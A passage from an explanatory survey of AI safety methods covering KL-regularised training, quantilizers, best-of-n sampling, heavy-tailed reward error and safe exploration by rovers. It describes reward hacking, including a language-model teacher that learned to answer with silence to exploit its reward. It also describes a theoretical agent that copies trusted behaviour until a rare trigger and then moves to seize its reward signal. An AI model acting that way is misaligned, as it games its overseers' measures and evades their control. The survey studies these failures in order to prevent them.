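|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0 |
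| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% | 0 |

The last column is the strongest part of the guarantee, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes that it holds whenever the divergence is finite. If the corridor's operator never dashes, a robot with any finite budget never dashes either. The guarantee protects much less against events that are rare but possible under the trusted policy. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent make an event certain if the trusted policy causes it once in 22,026 episodes, because e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026.

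*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for an agent that gives a single response to a prompt, with a penalty instead of a budget. The probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(reward/λ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the reference. That factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and 22,026 when λ is 0.1.

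*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, under the same formula, a behaviour becomes more common than in the base model exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential of the reward among the base model's own responses. If raters slightly prefer flattery, fine-tuning increases it, and the penalty only limits the size of the increase.

### Why closeness to an imitation is different

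KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a trained agent and a trusted policy can both be close to the same base policy while the agent is far from the trusted policy. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues show this with coins. Suppose the trusted policy is a coin that never lands heads, and the base policy and the trained agent are both coins that land heads 1% of the time. The trained agent's divergence from the base policy is zero, and the trusted policy's divergence from the base policy is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. But the trained agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the agent sometimes lands heads and the trusted policy never does.

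Imitation learning usually minimises KL(trusted‖base), as in this example. This objective penalises the imitator for giving low probability to actions the demonstrator takes, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to actions the demonstrator never takes. Reinforcement learning can then find those actions and make them more likely.

The paper's theorem gives the amount of probability that a very careful imitator must leave on behaviour the demonstrator has never shown. This imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which gives weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator. Suppose the corridor has a lamp that has never been lit, and the operator has never dashed. The record fits both "the operator never dashes" and "the operator never dashes until the lamp comes on, and always dashes after that". If the second hypothesis takes 10 more bits to write down, its prior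 weight is 1/1,024 of the first one's. Both have made identical predictions so far, so the past data hasn't changed that ratio.

When the lamp comes on, an imitator with just these two hypotheses gives a dash a probability of about one in a thousand, so an agent that dashes incurs a divergence of ln 1,025, or about 6.9 nats. After the dash, the imitator assigns probability 1 to the second hypothesis and to dashing from then on, so later dashes add no divergence. The agent can therefore switch permanently to something the operator would never do, with a total divergence of only about 6.9 nats.

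The general proof applies this trick to every hypothesis at once. For each one it constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, then predicts a policy that pursues the agent's utility function U. The twins' programs are longer by a fixed number of bits, so they hold at least a fixed share of the weight when E happens. For any target v below the highest utility that the imitator's model of the world considers achievable, there is a policy π that exceeds v with

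KL(π‖imitator) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)] ln 2.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies a given object, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d covers the code for searching through policies. The 2024 statement of the theorem divides by ln 2 where its proof multiplies by it, so the stated bound is looser but still true.

Twenty nats are about 29 bits, less than four characters of text. A program that searches for good policies is surely longer than that, so the theorem doesn't show that 20 nats over an agent's whole lifetime would be unsafe. But the theorem's bound does not grow with the length of the lifetime, while the total divergence allowed by a per-action limit does. At 0.01 nats per action, an agent accumulates 10,000 nats over a million actions, enough for a program of about 1,800 characters. Cohen and colleagues therefore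 advise practitioners to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token (a token is a word or part of a word).

The result is alarming only under further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal, is clever enough to see this, and has no safe way of doing nearly as well. The agent must also be able to wait until E happens, following the base policy exactly until then so that it incurs no divergence penalty.

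### Why more recordings barely help

The amount of training data affects the bound only through K(E), because more experience leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. More demonstrations also make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but under this bound that accuracy does not justify a looser budget.

That effect is extremely weak. Reaching any given step for the first time is an unprecedented event, and some very large step numbers have very short descriptions. After a billion steps, for example, step 10¹⁰⁰ is still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

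This proposition puts no limit on how long the agent has to wait, so an event like step 10¹⁰⁰ poses no danger in practice. The practical worry arises because new things keep happening. The paper's example is self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure might not help. Cohen and colleagues also examine total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An agent constrained by this distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its flawed reward, even if the base policy is the trusted policy. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents outcomes that have zero probability under the base policy.

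### A teacher who learns to say nothing

The experiment in the same paper tests whether something similar happens with a real language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student without fine-tuning. After each student reply, the model DistilBERT scored how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base policy, so the penalty measured how far the teacher departed from what Mixtral would have written.

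Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not tune it. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built a total limit of 10 or 20 nats per episode into the network. Training took 6 million steps, and the limit rose gradually from zero during the first half.

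With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns use so few tokens that many fit into one episode. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very few nats. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns, which used nats only at the switch. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

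Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95% margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. More optimisation consistently produced a worse and simpler teacher. Doubling the episode length without changing the budget halved the divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents.

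These results come from three runs with a budget of 20 nats and three with 10. A fourth 10-nat run earned much less reward than the others, and the researchers discarded it as insufficiently optimised. That suits their aim of seeing what a successful optimiser does with its budget, but the 10-nat figures therefore leave out the one agent in four that failed to find a high-reward strategy.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent's divergence from human behaviour is probably above 10 nats, while its divergence from Mixtral is at most 10. The figure for human behaviour is a plausible guess, since nobody can compute that divergence.

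The paper acknowledges a gap between the experiment and the theorem. Mixtral is not a Solomonoff inductor, and both the model and the fine-tuning were too weak to produce the predicted failure exactly. Silence was simple and rewarding, but its simplicity was unrelated to its optimality, so the experiment does not confirm that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. It does support the claims that an imitator has difficulty ruling out simple behaviour and that a reinforcement learner exploits this. The outcome, a silent teacher that the paper calls condescending, was also bad but not catastrophic.

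### Measuring distance from a pessimistic imitator

The proposed remedy is to use the lowest-probability imitator from the previous section, which the paper calls pessimistic, as the base policy. While its top set includes the true demonstrator, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the reference probabilities can only raise a KL divergence, so for every policy π

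KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator).

If a policy's divergence from the imitator is within budget, its divergence from the demonstrator is therefore also within budget, and the designer doesn't need a triangle inequality. The pessimistic imitator is thus a conservative approximation of the demonstrator, with a small probability of failure that the designer can in principle choose. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the earlier corridor example, the imitator gave creeping a probability of 0.5, while the operator's own probability was 0.8. A robot that always creeps has a measured divergence of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats from the imitator and a true divergence of 0.22 nats from the operator.

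The lamp no longer lets the robot dash either. The "never dashes" hypothesis gives dashing a probability of zero, so the lowest probability for dashing is zero. If the lamp hypothesis is still plausible, the lowest probability for every other action is also zero, because the lamp hypothesis gives those actions a probability of zero. The robot then has no permitted action and must ask the operator.

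This is also the main drawback. In the corridor the lowest probabilities add up to only 0.7, so every decision in cell 3 uses at least ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats of the budget, even under the most faithful policy. A budget of 10 nats would run out after 28 such decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and assign zero utility to interrupted histories so that it declines only when it has to.

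Nobody has tested this with a language model, because nobody has a tractable approximation of the imitator that preserves the inequality.

Readers raised a different objection when Cohen and colleagues presented the work on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do what people cannot, and that designers then need a more direct definition of good and bad. Another pointed out that a person might sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would have taken. A third view was that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too, so imitation is not obviously more limited than learning from rewards.

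These replies dispute how useful it is to stay close to human behaviour, but not the theorem itself. The paper largely concedes the point, and says its approach should allow "decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best achievable. Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to fool a classifier. In both cases, an optimiser searches a small neighbourhood for where a learned model is most wrong.

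### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as another way to limit how far an optimiser strays from trusted behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks a trusted policy's actions by their reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with the same relative probabilities as the trusted policy. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted policy, and as q shrinks it approaches an agent that always takes the best action the trusted policy might take.

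Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the argument for its safety. If D(a) is the trusted policy's probability of action a, the quantilizer discards the actions outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q. (One action may straddle the cutoff, and it keeps only part of its share.) So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. For any cost c that is never negative,

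E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy causes an accident once in a million episodes, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 episodes. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or how to measure it. But if the trusted policy causes accidents in 2% of episodes, the bound is 200%, which is vacuous.

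This guarantee is much stronger than a KL budget of the same size, because the quantilizer limits every event separately, while an agent with a KL budget can use all of it on one event. The quantilizer's divergence from the trusted policy is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL budget of 4.6 nats would let the agent raise the probability of the one-in-a-million accident to as much as 38%.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the hidden cost could be any cost with a bounded average under the trusted policy. Carey shows that this depends on hidden effects being harmful. If the part of the designer's goal missing from the reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

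The "actions" here have to be entire plans, because a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% separately at every step could multiply the probability of an accident by 100 each time. After three steps, the bound would be a million times the original. Ranking entire plans exactly would take an impossible amount of computation, and *Quantilization*, a reference page from the LessWrong community, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

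Best-of-n sampling is a close relative that anyone can run. It draws n complete responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. A response can win only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. So

E[c] under best-of-n ≤ n × E[c] under the base model.

Best-of-100 thus has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, with no approximation error. Its reward is slightly lower. If there are no ties, its choice falls on average at the 99th percentile of the base model's responses, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

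The cost bound is relative to the source of the samples. If a learned imitation of a person does something forbidden once in a thousand responses, best-of-100 sampling from it may do it 10% of the time, even if the person never would. Best-of-n keeps the quantilizer's guarantee, but the guarantee is lost once a model of the person replaces the person.

Carey tested a rougher approximation of a quantilizer, an imitator trained on only the highest-reward demonstrations. The imitator never has access to the trusted distribution and copies the selected part of it imperfectly, so the bound on Q(a) no longer applies. Carey built three tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the designer wanted it to travel and stay upright. Ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks,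 and the approximate quantilizers did better.

The comparison with plain imitation was less encouraging. The version with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee would have applied. At q = 0.01, the hopping robot also learned from only about 38 of its 3,835 demonstrations.

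### When the reward has a heavy tail

Even a perfect copy of the trusted policy would leave another problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the agent's reward as the true value of its behaviour plus an error, and examines what happens if the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. Extremely large errors are then rare, but much more likely than under a normal distribution.

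They prove that in that case an agent can get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. The agent behaves normally except on rare occasions, when it produces something that is mistakenly given an enormous reward. Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An agent that raises the probability of exceeding 1,000 to 1% gains about 15 points of average reward at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the probability of exceeding a million to 1 in 100,000, it gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

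If true value has a light tail, such an agent is useless rather than dangerous, because its average true value stays close to the base policy's. But if harm also has a heavy tail, the same construction with harm in place of reward yields policies with a tiny divergence and arbitrarily large expected harm. A quantilizer's expected harm would still be at most 1/q times the trusted policy's, since the derivation makes no assumption about tails.

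Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without bound. This result depends on independence. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only when true value is mediocre, so selecting for extreme reward selects mediocre behaviour.

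To find out which case applies, they examined two openly available reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. Starling 7B's rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found only extremely improbable sequences with modest scores. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a heavy tail remains possible.

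If these reward models do have light tails, the theory predicts that optimising them causes harm only if error and value are dependent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found in experiments that optimising small reward models too hard reduces true quality, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the two are dependent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why fine-tuning on human feedback has worked. Bounding the reward removes the heavy-tail problem, but the agent still exploited the silent teacher's reward, which was bounded between 0 and 1.

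### The penalty in recent training recipes

Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as KL-regularised to a base policy, but published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 no longer fit that description. DeepSeek included the KL penalty when it trained its R1 model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Many developers have since removed the penalty.

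*MiMo* (2025), on a reasoning model from Xiaomi, reports that removing the penalty improved the model without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model, calls its removal "a common practice" and reports no over-optimisation. All five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) went without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the base model and the model in training did not both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

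Other papers keep the penalty for some purposes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject and finds that results in mathematics can be better with a weak penalty or none. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trains an agent to carry out long tasks in simulated apps, with a small penalty for moving away from a fixed base model. The agent scored 79.5 on the test with the penalty and 72.5 without it, although each figure comes from a single run. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), by contrast, some measures of quality got worse over long training only when the penalty was on.

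The arguments for and against the penalty concern test scores, stability and memory, and none of the comparisons measures how often a model does something its demonstrators would never do. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that the main technical reason for dropping the penalty is that GRPO already limits how far each update can move the policy. That limit is relative to the previous version of the agent, so over thousands of updates the agent can end up far from where it started. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a Kimi-style objective that similarly measures departure from the current policy.

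Where a penalty remains, it may be too weak to guarantee anything. *Explore More, Drift Less* sets the penalty coefficient to 10⁻⁴. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we ignore GRPO's rescaling, the exponential formula then allows an outcome to become up to e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as under the base model. This rules out only outcomes that have zero probability under the base model.

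## Exploring an unknown environment without getting trapped

An agent can stay close to trusted behaviour only where someone has already demonstrated it. A rover on unmapped ground has no such example to follow, so it has to try actions to learn their effects. Some mistakes are permanent, such as driving into a crater whose walls are too steep to climb.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safe exploration as keeping the ability to return. Enforcing this condition exactly is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter one that can be enforced efficiently. This conservative approximation reduces exploration. Later methods handle much larger problems, but in practice people usually run heuristic approximations of them.

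### Keeping a way back

An MDP is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Most earlier exploration algorithms assumed this. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus to the reward of every poorly known action, which draws the agent towards whatever it has tried least. That works well if the agent can eventually recover from any mistake, but not if some mistakes are permanent, such as crashing a helicopter.

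Moldovan and Abbeel require only that the agent can probably get back. The agent starts in a home state and has a belief β, which is a probability distribution over possible environments. It follows an exploring policy until a random moment T, when its operator recalls it, and then switches to a return policy. The exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[probability of reaching home from S_T] ≥ δ,

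where S_T is the agent's state at the recall, and the average covers both the possible environments and the places where the recall might find the agent.

This probability is only as accurate as the belief it is computed from. A 0.98-safe policy may be certain to strand the agent in 2% of the possible environments. The condition also assumes realizability.

The same return policy also has to work in every possible environment, because the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely worlds, where the way home goes through one state in the first world and a different state in the second. The agent has to guess which way to go, even though both worlds have a way home.

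### One uncertain cliff

Suppose a grid has three squares in a row, with the rover's home on the left, a hollow in the middle, and unexplored ground on the right. The rover can always drop into the hollow. Every attempt to climb back succeeds if the cliff is low enough and fails otherwise. The rover assigns an 80% probability to the cliff being low enough, as in one of Moldovan and Abbeel's test grids.

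A tempting shortcut is to plan in the average environment, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of what happened before.

| Attempts to climb back | Chance of return under the belief | Chance of return in the average environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 100% |

A rover that plans in the average environment will drop into the hollow even if its designer requires a safety level of 0.99. Averaging discards the fact that trying again won't help if the cliff is too high to climb.

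### Why the exact condition is NP-hard

The hardness proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms, where a term is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes at least one term in every clause true.

Moldovan and Abbeel turn such a formula into a map. The agent can travel from home to a state S, but the only way back passes through one checkpoint for each clause. Each checkpoint has three gates, one per item in the clause, and the agent can pass through a gate only if that gate's item is true. The agent considers all combinations of values equally likely. If it goes to S and waits there for the recall, it has some chance of getting home exactly when some combination opens a gate at every checkpoint, which means the formula has a solution. A fast way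 to check even this simple policy would therefore give a fast way to solve every 3SAT problem.

With n variables, the chance of return can be as low as 1 in 2ⁿ, so the published reduction applies to very low safety levels. Adding a bridge from S directly to home that exists with probability just below δ extends the reduction to higher levels. The policy is then δ-safe only if the gates raise the chance of return to at least δ.

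### A stricter condition that is easy to compute

The replacement problem takes five steps.

1. Give the return policy 1 point for reaching home, and end the run there. Its expected reward is then its probability of getting home.
2. Let the operator recall the agent with probability 1 − γ at every step. The average over recall times becomes an ordinary discounted sum.
3. Replace the belief with the average environment, but add a penalty for uncertainty to every action. If P is the probability of moving to state s′ in one possible environment and p is its average over the belief, the penalty is σ = Σ E[min(0, P − p)], where the sum runs over all next states s′. It is never positive.
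4. Find the return policy with the highest penalised value, v(s), from each state s.
5. Find the exploring policy with the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to E[Σ γᵗ((1 − γ)v(sₜ) + γσ(sₜ, aₜ))] ≥ δ.

Step 4 is an ordinary MDP and step 5 is a CMDP, so linear programming can solve both. After each move, the agent updates its belief and repeats the calculation.

The proof of safety depends on the penalty in step 3. Moldovan and Abbeel first show that a different penalty, Σ E[(P − p)V], where V is the probability of getting home from s′ in each possible environment, would make the average environment agree exactly with the belief. Computing it would require evaluating the policy in every possible environment, which they want to avoid. Because V is a probability, (P − p)V is never lower than min(0, P − p), so replacing the exact penalty with σ cannot raise the calculated safety. If the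 calculated safety is at least δ, the true safety is too. The argument applies to both the return journey and the outward one.

For the cliff, the exact penalty is −0.16 per attempt and σ is −0.32. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the rover where it was, so the calculated chance of return satisfies

v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32,

which gives v = 0.6. The exact penalty would give the correct 0.8. The rover therefore treats a 20% risk as a 40% risk, and Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid.

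More generally, if the cliff is climbable with probability q, the calculated chance is 2q − 1. If the designer sets δ to 0.9, the rover descends only if q is at least about 0.95. When q is 0.5, the bound is zero and so provides no guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only one plan at a time, because in the published algorithm the rover's current position becomes the new home whenever it replans. If each of 35 successive moves carried an independent 2% risk of leaving the rover unable to return, its chance of avoiding every trap would be about 49%.

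### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids whose squares had random heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. An R-MAX explorer without the safety constraint soon got stuck in pits. The constrained explorer uncovered more of the map in randomly generated grids of 100 to 1,600 squares, because a trapped explorer stops discovering new squares.

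The second test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height maps from an orbiting camera. The rover moved between squares 20 metres wide and could descend slopes of up to 45° and climb slopes of up to 5°. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the rover's uncertainty about the height map, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Explorer | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
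|---|---|---|
| Safe, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| Safe, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| Safe, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit in the average environment did just as badly, as the cliff example would suggest. The rover could not explore at all at a safety level of 1. The test covers a single patch of terrain, but it shows that the conservative approximation still let the rover explore. A grid of 5,000 squares is tiny by current standards, though, and the rover had to solve a new linear program at every step.

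### SafeMDP and smooth terrain

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm that makes the problem easier by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. The agent doesn't know the value of a safety feature, such as the steepness of a slope, which must stay above a threshold h.

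The algorithm must start with a set of states known to be safe. The safety feature must also be smooth, with a known bound on its RKHS norm and a known limit L on how fast it can change. If a visited state's safety is at least l, a state at distance d from it has safety of at least l − Ld. The agent may go there if this lower bound is above the safety threshold h and there is a safe route in and out. Among the permitted states that could enlarge the safe set, the agent visits the one whose safety it is least certain about.

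Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen precision. This guarantee is stronger than Moldovan and Abbeel's because it covers the whole run and ensures complete exploration. However, it depends on the smoothness bounds, which designers rarely know.

The test of SafeMDP used a 120 by 70 metre area in the same region of Mars, divided into squares one metre wide. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. It got stuck without the check on return routes, and attempted an unsafe climb without the check on slopes.

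The rover experiment did not use the safety margin from the theorem. The proof requires a margin of √β standard deviations, where β is at least 300γₜ ln³(t/δ). Here t is the number of measurements, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and γₜ is the most information that t measurements could give about the terrain. With a 5% failure probability and the experiment's noise levels, the margin at the 525th measurement would be more than 480 standard deviations, which is so wide that hardly any unvisited state could be classified as safe.

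Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives a margin of 1.4 standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity falls below its mean by more than that about 8% of the time. They also classified states as safe directly from the model's predictions, without using the distance rule. They say they chose β for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run, and that Moldovan and Abbeel assumed the same. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the rover's good record, which is evidence about the heuristic version.

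### Learning to reset

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu et al., 2017) brought the idea to neural networks by training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to bring the robot back to its starting position. The forward policy may take an action only if the reset policy's Q-value, an estimate of its future reward after that action, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the reset policy takes over. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the Q-value estimates the probability of getting back to the starting position, so the threshold corresponds to δ.

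This design keeps Moldovan and Abbeel's condition but drops the proof. The value they calculate is a lower bound on the true chance of return under the belief, while a learned Q-value can be too high or too low. Eysenbach and colleagues used an ensemble of 20 networks to reduce these errors. They acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

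The method reduced manual resets in simulation. On a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut them by 78%. A simulated arm learned to push a puck with half as many resets as ordinary training, and a running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many. Reductions this large save a lot of work when each reset takes someone a few minutes, but they help little if the first fall destroys the robot.

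*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility even more simply. After each action, the agent checks whether it returns to the earlier state within K steps, and keeps a running average of the results. This measures how often the agent does go back rather than whether it could, and the agent must again try the action first.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested both methods and several others in simulated environments with traps of adjustable size. In a navigation task with the largest trap, Leave no Trace ended nearly every run permanently stuck. It never got stuck in a copy of the environment with the same layout but an escapable trap, which isolates irreversibility as the cause.

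They also built a shield that takes control when a network predicts that the agent is unlikely to return, and compared it with a perfect shield that checks each state by searching for an escape in the simulator.

| Trap size | Stuck, no shield | Stuck, learned shield | Stuck, perfect shield | Reached goal, perfect shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 85% | 21% | 0% | 54% |
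| 0.75 | 89% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 93% | 91% | 0% | 0% |

The learned shield worked well for small traps but hardly at all for large ones, where its training data covered too few of the necessary escapes. With the perfect shield, the agent always avoided the trap but never reached the goal when the trap was large.

In another task, a robot arm had to stop a cube that was already sliding towards the edge of a table. The network predicted falls very accurately, but at the hardest setting the cube fell in 95% of runs even with the perfect shield, because the arm could not get in front of it in time. Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee and SafeMDP's both require the agent to start in a state from which it can still return, and no shield can make up for starting in a state from which it can't.

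### Planning for every plausible model

Recent papers that include proofs usually replace the average over a belief with a worst case. The agent learns a model of its environment, keeps the set of all models consistent with the data, and accepts a policy only if it is safe under every model in the set. Searching this set exactly is intractable in continuous environments.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the original idea of a way back. Every plan must end in a known safe set under all plausible models, but the agent can replan before it gets there, so it need not return. The paper proves safety with high probability over a single run without resets, assuming a known bound on the RKHS norm, limits on how sharply the environment responds to actions, and a safe set at the start. The agent can't discover safe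 policies that are separated from its current ones by unsafe policies.

Other methods limit expected cost and restart after every episode. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised algorithm stays within its safety limits with high probability, then offers a practical variant for tasks such as control from camera images. The variant did break its limits, though much less often than other methods.

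*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) avoids the worst-case search with a method much like Moldovan and Abbeel's. It evaluates costs in the average model, adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty, and proves that the penalised cost is never lower than the worst-case cost. When the cost so far plus the penalised cost of continuing reaches the limit, the agent switches to a policy already known to be safe.

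The approximation is conservative up to this point. The practical version, however, estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and the proof applies only if that estimate is large enough everywhere. On a real remote-controlled race car, the method roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy and stayed within its cost limit in five repetitions.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw M random models and require a policy to be safe under each of them, with a safety margin. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the truth. For a system with four state variables, a norm bound of 2 and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least about 8,900 models, and more under a stricter definition of "close". The experiments used 30 models with Gaussian processes (GPs) and 5 with neural networks.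 Vignola and colleagues found this sufficient in practice, but state that the neural version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

Their main Gaussian-process experiments also departed from the proof by drawing a fresh outcome at every step, whereas the theory requires each sampled model to stay fixed throughout a simulated run. That would bring back the problem with the cliff, since a rover that redraws the cliff's height at every attempt will eventually climb it in simulation. Redrawing did no visible harm in the two tasks tested, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, neither of which depends on a single unknown fact about whether the agent can return.

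### Whether reversibility is the right condition

Ray, Achiam and Amodei call the focus on ergodicity flawed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Safety Gym test suite. They grant that it can be a good rule of thumb in robotics, but object that it rules out good irreversible actions, such as a surgical robot removing a tumour, as well as bad ones. They prefer explicit limits on cost.

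The condition can also permit harm. In the Mars experiment, the state recorded only the rover's position, so a rover that crushed an instrument and drove home would have counted as safe. If the state recorded everything, including battery charge and wheel wear, the rover could never return exactly to an earlier state. A designer therefore has to decide which differences matter, which is much like writing a cost function.

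Still, returnability is useful when nobody can list the dangers in advance, because the designer only has to specify a home. It also protects learning, since a trapped agent gathers no more useful data. SafeMDP's tests suggest combining returnability with explicit safety limits, because the rover failed when it checked only slopes and also when it checked only return routes. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows this, since a designer can limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set or require that the agent can get home within a fixed number of steps.

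## Bounding the probability of harm with a Bayesian world model

Requiring a way back protects an agent only from getting trapped. A broader ideal is to refuse any action that would be dangerous under at least one plausible theory of the world. Some researchers build this caution into the agent's own planning, and others put it in a separate checker that can block any agent's actions. Theorems support both versions, but both need a search over theories that nobody can complete.

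### An agent that plans for the worst credible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a Bayesian agent with a list of world models, which may be infinite. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total.
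2. It finds the plan π that does best in the worst of these models, which means making min V(π, ν) as large as possible. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of plan π in model ν, and the minimum runs over the models it kept.
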